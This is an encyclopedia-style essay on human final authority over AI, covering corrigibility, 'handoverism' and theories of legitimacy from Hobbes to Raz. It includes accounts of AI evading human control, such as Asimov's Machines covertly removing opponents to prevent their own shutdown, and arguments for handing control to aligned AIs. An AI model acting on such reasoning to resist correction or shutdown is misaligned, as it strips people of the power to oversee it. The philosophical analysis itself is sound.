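# Human final authority over AI as a standing principle of political legitimacy

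## What the principle says and what it is set against

Human final authority over artificial intelligence (AI) is a principle in political philosophy and AI governance. Its supporters hold that people should permanently keep the last word over AI, including the power to overrule, replace or dismiss any AI that makes decisions for them, even one with good values and better judgement than every human government. The principle concerns the right to rule, so it allows AI to do the daily work of governing. A supporter can let an AI draft budgets, run hospitals and settle thousands of questions a day, provided people can take the job back whenever they choose. The principle rules out only a permanent surrender of that power.

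Most people who want humans in charge of AI today want this because engineers do not yet know how to guarantee that a very capable system will behave well, and a system that behaves badly does less damage if somebody can still switch it off. The principle would keep humans in charge even after engineers could guarantee good behavior, and this further claim is the one in dispute.

### Four terms

Alignment is the match between what an AI pursues and what its makers, or humanity as a whole, intend or value. The best-known picture of failed alignment comes from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, who imagined an AI built to make paperclips that uses human beings as raw material for more of them. Such a disaster doesn't require malice. In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023) retells the story with builders who fail to foresee where the goal they set will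 lead.

Corrigibility is an AI's disposition to accept correction, retraining and shutdown by humans. An AI could be corrigible without being aligned, or the reverse. One with poor values might still stop on command, while one with excellent values and great confidence in its own judgement might refuse because it foresaw that stopping would do harm.

A superintelligence, in Bostrom's definition, which Sparrow quotes, is a mind that far exceeds human thinking in "virtually all domains of interest". Much of the alarm about such systems comes from the idea of an intelligence explosion, which the mathematician I. J. Good described in the 1960s. People build an AI slightly more intelligent than themselves, that AI builds one slightly more intelligent again, and so on. Because an AI's intelligence probably depends mostly on its software, the process might happen very quickly, perhaps too quickly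 for anyone to interrupt it.

Handover, which some authors call "handoff", is a deliberate or accepted transfer of society's high-stakes decisions from humans to AI. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* lists handoff by a company, a government, a coalition of governments and humanity as a whole. Handover can be more or less complete, and it need not be announced. *Types of Handoff to AIs* treats handing over decisions as a distinct type and describes a programmer who stops choosing how to structure the code, gives the AI a general goal, and accepts whatever comes back unless it is obviously insane. It also takes a larger example from *AI 2027*, a published scenario of how AI might develop. By July 2028 in that scenario, the United States has an army of superintelligences instructed to obey a human Oversight Committee. Humans remain in control in some sense, but the AIs make basically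 all the important decisions.

### The benevolent AI case

A thought experiment helps isolate what is distinctive about the principle. Suppose an AI judges better than any human government, and people know its values are good, so nobody suspects it of feigning good conduct or fears that its values will soon decay. Engineers cannot yet deliver anything close to this. But these assumptions remove the ordinary reasons for keeping humans in control, so any reasons that remain must be of a different kind.

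Human control over AI is a standing principle if the reason for it would still hold after somebody proved the AI's values were good, and a transitional safeguard if the reason lapses once an AI can show itself trustworthy. People who hold these two views can agree about every question of AI policy for decades.

Suppose a government lets an AI run its power grid, its hospitals and its response to epidemics, under a law that allows the cabinet to switch the AI off by a simple vote. The AI performs superbly for thirty years. Inspectors whom nearly everyone trusts then report that its values are good and its judgement is better than the cabinet's, and its admirers propose a bill to remove the off switch. Their reasons are sensible. A usurper could seize the switch, or a frightened cabinet could use it in the middle of an epidemic. And when the cabinet and the AI disagree, the AI is more likely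 to be right, so using the switch would, on average, leave the country worse off.

Anna and Peter, two members of parliament, have voted together for thirty years to keep the switch. Anna always saw it as insurance, so when the inspectors' report convinces her that the danger is gone, she votes for the bill to remove it. Peter believes the same report but votes against the bill. He saw the switch as the way citizens kept the final say over their common life, and an excellent AI does not replace that. An observer could not have known from their earlier votes that they disagreed.

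Ruth, a third member, also votes against the bill, but only because she doubts that any inspector could establish such a thing. This is a common position. In *Handing over humanity*, the scientist and writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) wonders in passing how people could ever determine that an AI is benevolent. Ruth may always vote with Peter, but she agrees with Anna about what the switch is for, and she would change sides if she came to believe the report. Even if her doubt never goes away, it is about the AI, while Peter objects to the arrangement itself.

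Peter's reason need not be decisive every time, either. If the only way to avert a catastrophe were an AI that no one could stop, he might vote for the bill himself. He would then think that his country had given up something of value to survive, while Anna would think it had given up nothing.

The standing principle therefore has a drawback that the safeguard does not. In the benevolent AI case, people who keep the last word can expect to use it badly, and Peter has to explain to Anna why that is worth accepting. The disagreement also affects laws that people might draft now, long before any such AI exists. Anna thinks a statute that guarantees human control should say when the guarantee ends, while Peter thinks it should have no end date.

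Much published support for handover takes the same form as Anna's. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, thinks it very important to hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs once they are aligned, coherent and well-tested. These AIs would change their values as they reflected on philosophy, so inspectors would have the harder task of vouching for values the AIs had not yet reached. The essayist Scott Alexander, in a passage that Teslo quotes, likewise wants people to "determine to our own satisfaction" that a godlike AI is fully aligned before they let it choose a direction for humanity.

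### From Asimov to "handoverism"

Isaac Asimov's 1950 short story "The Evitable Conflict" describes something close to the benevolent AI case. Four great computers, the Machines, manage the world's economy in the middle of the twenty-first century, and their design forbids them to harm people. Small failures start to appear, such as a canal falling behind schedule and a steel firm producing too much. Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government, consults the robot psychologist Susan Calvin, who works out that the errors are deliberate. The Machines have been removing their political opponents from positions of influence, with slight harm to them, because they calculate that humanity would suffer if the Machines were destroyed. Byerley protests that mankind has lost its say in its own future. Calvin replies that it never had one, because markets, climate and war had always determined that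 future, and that conflict has at last become avoidable.

In Asimov's story, the Machines in effect take away people's ability to turn them off. They do so for good reasons, but no parliament votes on it, and Byerley and Calvin can only argue about how to feel. Calvin's reply, that people never had this power in the first place, is still a serious challenge to the principle.

Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, wrote a year later that people would at some stage "have to expect the machines to take control". Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, quotes the line in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, was blunter when he told an interviewer in 1970, "Once the computers got control, we might never get it back." He added that people would then survive at the computers' sufferance. "If we're lucky, they might decide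 to keep us as pets." Sparrow later based an argument about freedom on this remark.

Most writers who took such predictions seriously looked for ways to make a good outcome more likely. In 2001 the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky named this project Friendly AI. Sparrow summarises the problem as how to make sure that the AIs descended from the first one people build stay sympathetic to humanity and keep its interests in view. Yudkowsky and those who followed him assumed that a superintelligence could find a way around any restraint humans placed on it, so safety would have to come from the machine's own motives. It would have to start out wanting to serve human interests and never wish to change that desire.

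Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these worries to a wide readership. It described two main ways AI could lead to disaster. An AI's goals might evolve until it saw humans as a threat or a nuisance, or people might give it a goal without understanding what pursuing it would involve. Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) proposed a way to address the second danger. Russell argues that a capable machine with a fixed objective will gather resources and defend itself against interference, because interference would stop it from reaching the objective. He would instead build machines that aim at whatever humans prefer but remain uncertain what that is, so that a human reaching for the off switch is evidence that the machine has made a mistake. The machine accepts shutdown because of this uncertainty, so it would lose its reason to do so if it became certain. In Anna and Peter's terms,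 the design provides a transitional safeguard.

Friendly AI, Bostrom's control problem and Russell's uncertain machines are all mainly about how to get a good outcome. Sparrow complained in 2023 that writers had paid a great deal of attention to whether AI would be friendly and very little to the power a friendly AI would have over people. The study of that power got its own word in 2026.

The term "handoverism" spread in the autumn of 2026. In Parekh (2026), *AI: 'Handoverism'*, the technology commentator Michael Parekh traces it to the AI safety community and credits the cleanest definition to an essay that Alexander published in October. Alexander separated successionism and handoverism, two ideas that critics tended to lump together. Successionists think that AI should succeed humans as rulers of the Earth, even at the expense of human interests. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* describes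 theirs as an outlook that presents humanity's replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable. Handoverists put human interests first and think that well-aligned AIs in control may serve those interests best. The principle of human final authority rules out both, but handoverism is harder to argue against, because its supporters also want a good future for people and differ about who should be in control.

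Also in October, Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, told an audience at Harvard that the AI industry had largely accepted a future in which machines take increasing control of companies and governing bodies. The Harvard Crimson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* that he stressed this agreement did not amount to approval: "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable." Ball published the lecture in November as an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), with a note that the views were his own.

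Teslo's essay appeared on 11 November, three weeks after she had moved to San Francisco. It opens with a conversation with someone who builds AI at one of the large laboratories. He expected a superintelligence to rule over humanity permanently. He did not prefer that outcome, but saw no alternative once superintelligence existed, and he most feared that everyone might die. Teslo had found this way of thinking common, and asked what democracy could mean in such a world and when most of humanity would have consented to it. On 16 November the venture capitalist Bill Gurley urged everyone thinking about AI to learn the word, in a post that had drawn 136,000 views when Parekh reproduced it. By the end of the month AI executives were arguing publicly over who wanted a handover, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had denied wanting one, as Lovely (2026) reports in *Dario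 Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*.

Gurley applied the new word "handoverism" both to the belief that humanity should hand over control and to the belief that it inevitably will. Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, reserves it for the belief that humanity should. Teslo's acquaintance at the laboratory would be a handoverist on Gurley's usage but arguably not on Williams's. The principle of human final authority contradicts only the recommendation, since someone can think a handover both very likely and wrong. The forecast still matters, because a principle that nobody could follow would be of little use. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, raises this problem. He dislikes handover, but every alternative he knows of seems to him worse or unstable, apart from not building superintelligence.

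### The arguments in outline

Any verdict on the principle depends on what people must be able to do to have final authority and on what gives a ruler legitimacy. Legitimacy here means the moral right to rule, which is distinct from ruling well or winning acceptance.

Supporters of handover argue that a well-aligned AI would govern better than people do, and that refusing it would lead to lost lives and lower welfare. Defenders of the standing principle reply on several grounds. Some hold that democratic self-government has a value that no outside ruler can replace. Others hold that people who live at the mercy of a ruler are unfree, even if the ruler is kind. Still others argue that because uncertainty about what people want will persist, people must keep the means to correct whoever acts for them.

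Philosophers also disagree about whether a people can alienate its final authority, meaning give it up with no power to take it back. Another dispute is whether an AI is the kind of thing that could hold public office or be one of the people who share in final decisions. Sceptics about the whole enterprise object that people who rely on machines they no longer understand may formally keep final authority but be unable to exercise it in practice.

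## What counts as final authority

Final authority is the recognised and usable power to make the last decision on a question. The power is recognised if it is valid in law and the officials who apply the law accept it. It is usable if its holders could exercise it tomorrow and get the result they wanted. Citizens who could get rid of an AI only by storming its data centres have power, but it isn't recognised. A legal right to dismiss an AI may not be usable if that AI runs every police station and payment system.

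Final authority has four parts. Suppose a city council puts an AI in charge of its water supply. The council sets the goals if it decides how to weigh cheap water against clean rivers. It can overrule a decision if it can stop the AI from closing a particular reservoir. It can replace the decider if it can dismiss the AI and use engineers or a different AI instead. And it can change the rules if it can rewrite the ordinance that defines what the AI may decide and who checks its work.

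These powers can be held separately, and some matter more than others. A council that can rewrite the ordinance can give itself any of the other powers at its next meeting. If the AI controls the ordinance, it can abolish the council's right to overrule its decisions, or define that right so narrowly that the council can never use it. People can therefore do without the right to reverse individual decisions for a time, as long as they keep the power to restore it.

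People can lose the power to set the ends while keeping the right to vote. The political scientist Robert Dahl (1998), in *On Democracy*, imagines an association whose several hundred members speak freely, vote as equals and have every chance to learn about the options. A few members then propose that meetings may discuss only what an executive committee has put on the agenda, and that only the largest property holders may sit on the committee. The committee could then block any vote it might lose. Dahl's definition of democracy therefore gives the members final control of the agenda, so that policies are "always open to change by the members". Landauer (2023), in *Demos (a)kurios?*, finds that Aristotle already made control of the agenda central to being *kurios*, or supreme, in a city. An AI that drafted every bill could gain the same control as the committee, even if parliament voted on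 them all. Allowing any member to introduce a bill the AI had left out would prevent this.

### Work, approval, supervision and advice

Many arrangements that put people close to an AI's decisions give them no final authority. For example, suppose an AI runs a water system, opening valves and scheduling repairs. An engineer might have to approve each change before it happens, as a "human in the loop". A supervisor might let the AI act and step in when something looks wrong. The AI might also consult residents and then make the decision itself.

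The engineer might approve four hundred changes a day toward goals that someone else chose, with no say over whether the city keeps the AI. The supervisor is in much the same position. Residents might answer a survey every week, and the AI might nearly always do what they ask, but only because it chooses to. A council that has not discussed water for a year may still have final authority over it, because the council could dismiss the AI at short notice.

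### Delegation and alienation

Whoever delegates a task or an office, rather than alienating it, keeps the power to take it back. Delegation and alienation can look the same on the day of the transfer. In *De Cive*, the seventeenth-century English philosopher Thomas Hobbes distinguished them by asking when a people that has appointed a temporary ruler may meet again.

Hobbes says that if the people have fixed times to meet during a ruler's term, the ruler is only "the Prime Officer of the People", and they may remove him early. Hobbes's example is the Roman people, who made Fabius Maximus dictator and later gave his cavalry commander, Minucius, equal power. If the people have fixed only a meeting after the ruler's death, they still own the supreme power and he has the use of it while he lives. But if they may meet only when he summons them, Hobbes holds that they immediately cease to exist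 as a body and the ruler's authority is absolute. The ruler might have the same powers in all these arrangements, which differ in whether the people can act again without his permission.

In Part II of *Leviathan*, Hobbes says that subjects who have instituted a monarch outright "cannot without his leave cast off Monarchy", even if they all agree that they want to. He thought such a transfer of authority could bind people, but other philosophers have denied this.

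In *The Sleeping Sovereign*, the historian Richard Tuck explains modern democracy through the distinction between a lasting sovereign and a temporary government. A people can sleep while others govern and remain sovereign because Hobbes treated sovereignty as a "power" rather than an "act", according to The New Rambler's review of the book, *The People Reconsidered*. The distinction would suit an AI government well, since citizens could ignore such a government for years without losing their sovereignty. Field (2020), in *A Puzzle for Hobbes's Conception of Political Unity*, rejects the distinction both as a reading of Hobbes and as an idea. Anyone who accepts it must still ask whether the people could wake up. If citizens have forgotten how to run anything, the arrangement is close to alienation in practice, even if a law letting them recall the AI makes it delegation on paper.

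### What "disempowerment" means

People who worry about AI often say that it might disempower humanity, and "disempower" can refer to several different losses. The philosopher Adam Bales's *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024) starts from two kinds of power. Power over people is, roughly, the ability to get them to do what they otherwise wouldn't. Power to achieve things is the capacity to act in many ways, including to build a good life.

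One party can gain power to achieve things without anyone else losing anything. A researcher who cures cancer may grow rich while patients gain years to live as they like. Bales argues that one party's gain in power must be another's loss only for a certain kind of power over others, while the usual reasons for expecting AI to seek power concern the power to achieve things. Bales is answering people who argue that AI will disempower humans because all power works this way.

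Power over others doesn't always disempower them. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach who decides how the players train and who plays where, with their consent and for their benefit. He uses "domination" for illegitimate power over someone, "incapacitation" for losing the capacity to build a good life, and "disenfranchisement" for humanity losing its influence over the course of civilisation.

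Bales mostly considers AI systems that care nothing for human flourishing, but his categories also apply to benevolent AI. A benevolent AI wouldn't incapacitate people, who would probably be healthier and have more time and money than they do now. Whether it would dominate them is disputed, because philosophers disagree about whether unchecked power is illegitimate when used kindly. It would, however, disenfranchise them if they could not take decisions back from it. Bales imagines humans flourishing on Earth and controlling most of its resources, while AIs build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy in which humans have no say. He leaves it somewhat open whether this would count as disempowerment, because he finds it hard to separate that question from whether it would be bad.

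Humanity can avoid disenfranchisement without the people having final authority. In Bales's sense, humanity keeps its influence even if a single human dictator exercises all of it. A tyrant with an obedient army of AIs would therefore not disenfranchise humanity, though almost everyone else would have lost final authority. The arguments from self-government and freedom require final authority to rest with the people, meaning the body of members entitled to share in final political decisions.

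### Authority on paper and authority in use

Nominal authority exists on paper, while effective authority is the ability to make informed decisions that take effect. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models how one can exist without the other. A boss and a subordinate choose a project, and the boss always has the right to overrule the subordinate. Each may or may not find out which projects are good. If the boss finds out, she picks her favourite. If only the subordinate does, she approves whatever he proposes, because choosing blindly would probably turn out worse. He then has the real authority, although she keeps all her rights. This happens more often when she has too many decisions to make or too little time for each.

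Her expected payoff is

EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

Here B is what she gains from the best project, E is the chance that she informs herself, e is the chance that the subordinate does, α is the share of B that she can expect from his favourite project, and g(E) is her cost of becoming informed. She can expect eαB if she knows nothing and gets B if she knows everything, so complete knowledge is worth (1 − eα)B to her before subtracting g(E). If the subordinate is an official who informs himself 60% of the time and whose favourite project gives her 70% of B, knowing everything would raise her payoff by 58% of B. For an AI with 99% for both, the figure would be about 2%.

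A government that cares only about results therefore has less and less reason to stay informed as its AI becomes more capable and better aligned. The model includes only the value of the chosen project, which is also what Anna would consider, since she kept the off switch as insurance. Peter kept it because he thought citizens should have the final say. He would want the government to spend resources on knowledge that hardly ever improves a decision, because ministers without it can't tell when to overrule the AI.

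The debate over autonomous weapons produced a more exact account of what people must understand. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, argue that having a person in the loop isn't enough, since that person may have nothing to do but push a button when a light goes on. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

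A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to humans' relevant moral reasons and the facts that bear on them, so that it would act differently if either were different. One program that failed this condition had learned to sort photographs of wolves and huskies. It did well, but it was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

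A system meets the tracing condition if at least one person who helps design or use it can understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume the commanders are responsible, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody meets both requirements, so the weapon is outside meaningful human control even though nobody intends to misuse it.

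Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't require the controlling human to be nearby, to approve each action or to have good intentions. On their account, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack controls the weapon and is to blame for the attack.

Their account is mainly about responsibility, so it can't replace a definition of final authority. The tracking condition leaves open which humans' reasons the system must follow. A state's founders might meet both conditions by building an AI ruler that they understood perfectly and that followed their reasons faithfully, yet their grandchildren would have no way to change it. The account is more useful for testing whether people's legal powers are also effective.

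### Five cases

Of the five arrangements in the table, only the guardian breaches the principle by design. The car and the central bank appear to breach it but do not, and whether the other two do depends on details.

| Case | Who sets the ends | Revocable in law? | Revocable in fact? | Breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car | The passenger picks the destination, and the legislature makes the traffic rules | Yes | Yes | No |
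| Central bank run by an AI under a statute parliament can repeal | Parliament | Yes | Yes, while someone else could run monetary policy | No |
| AI president elected for a fixed term | Voters in broad terms, the president in detail | Yes, when the term ends | Yes, if the vote doesn't need the president's consent and a defeated president leaves | Only if the president can avoid the vote or ignore the result |
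| AI constitutional guardian that nobody can remove | The founders once, then the guardian as it interprets their text | No | Perhaps, by revolt | Yes |
| Human veto that nobody uses because the AI is always followed | The people on paper, and perhaps the AI in practice | Yes | Only if people could recognise a bad proposal and bear the cost of refusing it | Depends on whether they could |

A passenger in a self-driving car trusts it with their life and may have no steering wheel. But the car only carries out a trip the passenger chose, under rules made by a legislature that can change them or ban such cars altogether. In November 2026, Dario Amodei similarly distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task such as driving.

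An AI that ran a central bank would be governing, unlike one that drove a car. Its interest rates would affect mortgages and jobs across the country, and parliament might have no way to reverse a rate on the day the AI set it. Many parliaments already accept this from human central bankers, but they choose the goal, such as low inflation, and can repeal the law that established the bank. Even with that law unchanged, parliament's authority over the bank would become nominal if the last people who understood monetary policy retired, or if a rumour of repeal could start a financial panic.

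Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, brought the idea of an AI president into the debate over handover on the podcast of the research group Forethought, under the name "President Claude", after Anthropic's AI model. Voters might be unable to dismiss such a president or reverse its orders for a whole term, which is a serious loss of control. They would still have final authority by Hobbes's test, as long as the next election did not need the president's permission. They would lose that authority if the president could postpone the election or rewrite the law on who may vote, or if it made a decision nobody could undo, such as giving AIs permanent command of the army.

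The guardian breaches the principle even if it proposes nothing and only strikes down laws that violate the constitution, perhaps a dozen in a century. Citizens still choose their governments, pass their budgets and govern themselves far more than voters under an AI president do. But the guardian has the last word on every question it regards as constitutional, including which questions are constitutional. Human judges with life tenure are different because they die, elected politicians often choose their successors, and the people can usually amend the constitution. An amendment that let people remove the guardian by a three-quarters vote after a two-year delay would end the breach, even though that power would be slow and hard to use.

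Some supporters of handover might want the guardian to be permanent. The Forethought conversation also covered whether a handover should be reversible or whether people should "tie ourselves to the mast", as Odysseus did to hear the Sirens without steering towards them. But Odysseus had arranged to be untied once the ship had passed.

An unused veto is the hardest case to judge from outside. A cabinet might approve every proposal from its AI for ten years. The ministers may have read each proposal, asked their own staff for alternatives and agreed every time, or they may have signed papers they couldn't follow. The records would be identical. An inspector would learn more by slipping in a harmful proposal and seeing whether anyone refused it. Even ministers who spotted it might not have an effective veto if refusing the AI meant that the hospitals stopped working.

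### Must humans make every decision?

The principle of human final authority is weaker than the claim that humans must make every decision, though the two are easy to confuse. If humans made every decision, including those about the rules, no AI could have the last word, so the stronger claim implies the principle. The reverse doesn't hold, because the principle permits the car and the central bank, which the stronger claim forbids.

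Hardly anyone applies the stronger claim to human institutions. Aghion and Tirole point out that a country's president really controls only a small number of the executive branch's decisions, and few people conclude that the president has lost office. Machines already make some choices for good reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe aircraft systems that steer planes away from a collision. In a split-second emergency, the default policy is for the pilot to defer to the system, though the pilot may override it in certain circumstances. If a human had to decide each time, people would die, and the public would gain no authority over aviation, because it exercises that authority by setting the policy.

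Requiring humans to approve every AI decision could weaken their final authority. Suppose an AI makes 20,000 decisions a day and the law gives a hundred officials eight hours to approve them. Each official would have less than two and a half minutes per decision, and most would soon be approving decisions they had no time to understand, like Aghion and Tirole's overloaded boss. A legislature that spent two weeks a year reviewing the AI's goals and record, with its own expert staff, would probably understand the AI better and be more able to dismiss it.

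A narrower rule is more plausible. Some people, including the Holy See, hold that it is wrong in principle to let a machine control whether a human lives or dies, however advanced the machine. This view is compatible with letting AIs set interest rates and steer planes out of danger. It also rests on a different objection from the one behind the principle of human final authority. Even if a people kept every power to overrule and withdraw its AI weapons, on this view it would still be wrong for a machine to choose to kill someone.

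## What makes rule legitimate, and whether an AI could qualify

A government can rule well and still have no right to rule. Suppose a foreign army occupies a badly governed country, builds hospitals, ends corruption and keeps the courts honest. The inhabitants may live longer and earn more, and still think the army has no right to govern them. Someone could object to an excellent AI government for the same reason. Whether they would be right depends on what makes a ruler legitimate, and philosophers have given several incompatible answers.

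### Good rule, accepted rule and the right to rule

In *Justification and Legitimacy*, A. John Simmons (1999) distinguishes a state's legitimacy from its justification. Justifying the state means answering the anarchist, who thinks no state could be morally acceptable or worth having. This requires describing a kind of state that could really exist, that is morally permissible, and that people would have reason to prefer to any feasible life without a state. Because the argument is about a kind of state, it doesn't show that any particular state has rights over any particular people. Simmons's example is Robert Nozick's minimal state, which does little beyond protecting its residents. A minimal state that outsiders imposed entirely by force would still be the kind Nozick defended, but it would have no greater right to enforce justice than a group of its own subjects would.

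Simmons sees legitimacy as a bundle of moral rights that a state holds against its subjects. Only that state may impose binding duties on them, it may expect them to comply, and it may use force if they don't. Its subjects therefore owe it obedience. Other philosophers separate obedience from the right to enforce. Under the definitions Enoch uses in *On Estlund's democratic authority*, a state is legitimate if the process behind its commands makes it permissible to issue and enforce them, and it has authority if its commands can create duties. A state could then be entitled to collect a tax by force even though nobody did wrong by dodging it. Buchanan (2002), in *Political Legitimacy and Democracy*, considers legitimacy more central than authority to the morality of political power. Asking whether an AI could rule may therefore mean asking whether it could enforce its decisions without wronging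 anyone, or whether citizens would be wrong to disobey it.

Social scientists often follow the sociologist Max Weber in calling a regime legitimate if its subjects believe that it is. Engel (2026), in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that legitimacy is both descriptive and prescriptive, and recommends distinguishing the two. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, complain that writers on automated decisions often confuse public acceptance with what entitles the people in control of a system to make its decisions.

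Simmons objects that Weber's usage turns a judgement about a state into a report of its subjects' feelings, and that it would let a state earn the right to rule by indoctrinating them. People have often come to feel obligated to rulers who merely had irresistible power over them. An AI that could tailor persuasive messages to each citizen might win almost universal approval, but opinion surveys would measure only that approval, not whether the AI had any right to rule. Conversely, a legitimate government may be unpopular because its subjects are misinformed.

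### Actual consent

The seventeenth-century English philosopher John Locke held that nobody can come under another's political power "without his own consent". Simmons defends a version of this view in which each subject must actually consent, freely and with adequate information, and the ruler must stay within the terms of that consent. On Simmons's reading of Locke, the arrangement must also be a good bargain and morally acceptable, because nobody can bind themselves to an immoral arrangement.

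The benevolent AI's excellent record gives everybody a reason to consent to its rule, but having a reason to consent is not the same as consenting. If nine million out of ten million adults agree to let the AI govern them, it gains the right to rule only those nine million, even if the other million are just as healthy and prosperous under its rule. Simmons accepts that a state can be legitimate with respect to some people and not others, though its legitimacy with respect to each person is either complete or absent.

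On Simmons's account of Locke, the members of a society first create a state by unanimous consent, and that state then entrusts powers to a government. A legitimate state could therefore replace its ministers with an AI without asking every citizen to consent again, provided the terms they had accepted allowed it.

Consent theory gives defenders of human final authority limited support. Most people never chose the state they live in, so existing governments lack the same consent that an AI would lack. A parliament can therefore hardly cite lack of consent as a reason to exclude an AI. The theory also treats an AI the same way as a king or a committee. Some philosophers think nobody can sign away certain powers, but that limit on consent would apply to human rulers as well.

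### Raz's service conception

The Israeli philosopher Joseph Raz developed the theory of authority that is probably most open to AI rule. He called it the service conception because, in his view, an authority earns its position by serving the people it commands. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, calls it the most prominent and influential theory of legitimate authority. Raz (2006) restated and refined it in *The Problem of Authority*.

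Raz is concerned with practical authority, which gives people reasons to act, whereas theoretical authority gives them reasons to believe. A weather forecaster is a theoretical authority, and a tax office claims to be a practical one. Cyr (2019) brought this distinction into a discussion of government by AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority*. An AI could be the best economist in the world without anyone having a duty to do as it says. Legal status doesn't settle whether people have such a duty either. According to *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026), whether something is a legal authority always depends on a rule of a particular legal system that confers the power. Parliament could make an AI the national tax authority by statute, and citizens could still ask whether its tax bills bound them morally.

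An example helps explain the four parts of Raz's answer. Marta owns a bakery in a country where parliament has decided to fund hospitals, schools and roads through an income tax, and an AI works out what each person owes. Marta already has reasons to contribute. She uses the services, other people are paying for them, and she can afford a fair share. Her employees and children give her reasons not to pay more than that. Suppose her fair share is 12,000. She honestly calculates it as 10,500, because she doesn't know what other people earn or what a hospital costs. The AI bills her 12,080.

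Raz's dependence thesis holds that an authority's directives should be "based on reasons which already independently apply to the subjects". The AI meets this requirement if it sets Marta's bill by her income, her dependants and the cost of the services. It would breach the requirement if it cut her bill as a reward for praising it, even though she would enjoy the discount. Kirby adds that the authority must itself try to weigh these reasons. A system that had only learned in which postcodes people pay without complaint wouldn't qualify, even if most of its bills happened to be fair, much as the program that detected snow could not recognise wolves.

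Under the normal justification thesis, an authority is legitimate for a person if she would conform better to the reasons that apply to her by trying to follow its directives than by relying on her own judgement. Marta would underpay by 1,500 if she used her own calculation and overpay by only 80 if she followed the AI's bill, so she does better to follow the AI.

The pre-emption thesis concerns what Marta should do with the bill. If it were only advice, she might average it with her own estimate and pay 11,290, which is 710 less than her fair share because it includes part of her own error. Raz therefore holds that an authoritative directive replaces the subject's judgement of the reasons it covers. The bill gives her a reason to pay and what he calls an exclusionary reason, a reason not to act on certain other reasons. She can still believe that the AI is wrong and tell her member of parliament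 so.

*Against Deference to Authority* objects to this step, arguing that an automatic habit of obeying that people can break would probably produce better outcomes than exclusionary deference. Someone with such a habit who received a faulty bill for 1,208,000 would stop and make a phone call. The objection matters for human final authority because citizens who never examine an AI's directives will be poor at noticing when to overrule it.

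The independence condition excludes from authority any matter where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. Raz valued autonomy, and thought that autonomous people are "part creators of their own moral world" through the projects and relationships they choose. An AI that could always tell Marta correctly whom to marry would meet the normal justification thesis but would still have no authority over her marriage. Her tax bill is different because she needs it to be accurate and has little interest in working it out herself.

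Suppose the same AI also decides how to spend the taxes. It puts more money into cancer research, closes small rural schools and stops subsidising opera, and these choices fit the citizens' own reasons better than anything parliament would have chosen. The AI still meets the dependence and normal justification theses, so only the independence condition could deny it authority.

Whether it does depends on who has to be deciding for themselves. In Kirby's presentation, the condition protects individuals' say over their own lives, and a national budget isn't any individual's project. Marta has one vote among millions, so somebody else effectively sets the budget whether an AI or a parliament is in charge. On this reading, the AI would have authority over most public spending. But someone could argue that a people also shapes itself by choosing together what to support, and may reasonably care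 more about making that choice itself than about getting the best result. The AI would then have authority over which flood barrier to build but not over whether villages keep their schools. Raz's theory is compatible with this second reading but doesn't establish it, so the reading needs a separate argument for collective self-government.

The same gap appears in the dispute about the off switch. Suppose the AI directs parliament never to use the switch, and its judgement on this question is better than parliament's. Anna can accept that parliament should obey, but Peter needs to show that people should decide for themselves who has the last word, even if they decide badly.

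Raz's 2006 article adds that an authority's legitimacy must be knowable to its subjects. Kirby divides this requirement into two parts. Subjects must actually believe that the authority qualifies, and they must be able to confirm this by a reasonable inquiry. He thinks Raz must choose whether to keep the requirement. If Raz keeps it, people who obey are still relying on their own judgement about whom to obey. Dropping it would allow a government to have authority over citizens who reject its true view of the good life, which Raz's wider political theory needs. Placani, in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, criticises the theory for including the requirement at all.

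In the benevolent AI case people know that the AI is good, so it passes with or without the requirement. Outside the thought experiment, the requirement may be very hard to meet. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, calls the service conception the most promising path to legitimacy for AI government, but doubts that people could judge a superintelligence's record. They would have to compare its results with what would have happened otherwise, and its interventions might change the world too much for that. It could also foresee which statistics they would check and influence those statistics. Ruth's doubt is that Marta could know her fair share was 12,000 only by trusting some calculation, and the best one available would be the AI's.

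The legal philosopher Scott Hershovitz raises a different objection in *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority*. He argues that the normal justification thesis cannot deny legitimacy to a rational, expert dictator, and so fails to identify when democratic authorities are legitimate. *The Limits of Razian Authority* considers this a stronger objection than the complaint that Raz puts no limits on what an authority may command. The benevolent AI is such a dictator, and a supporter of AI rule may accept the result. Appealing to consent does not avoid it, because Raz thinks consent can justify an authority only in marginal cases, where the other considerations are already closely balanced.

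### Instrumentalism

Instrumentalism is the view that a form of rule is justified by its results alone. The American philosopher Richard Arneson has argued on these grounds that democracy is legitimate only if it produces better outcomes than the alternatives. Instrumentalists judge outcomes by standards such as justice, welfare or respect for rights, none of which depends on who is in charge.

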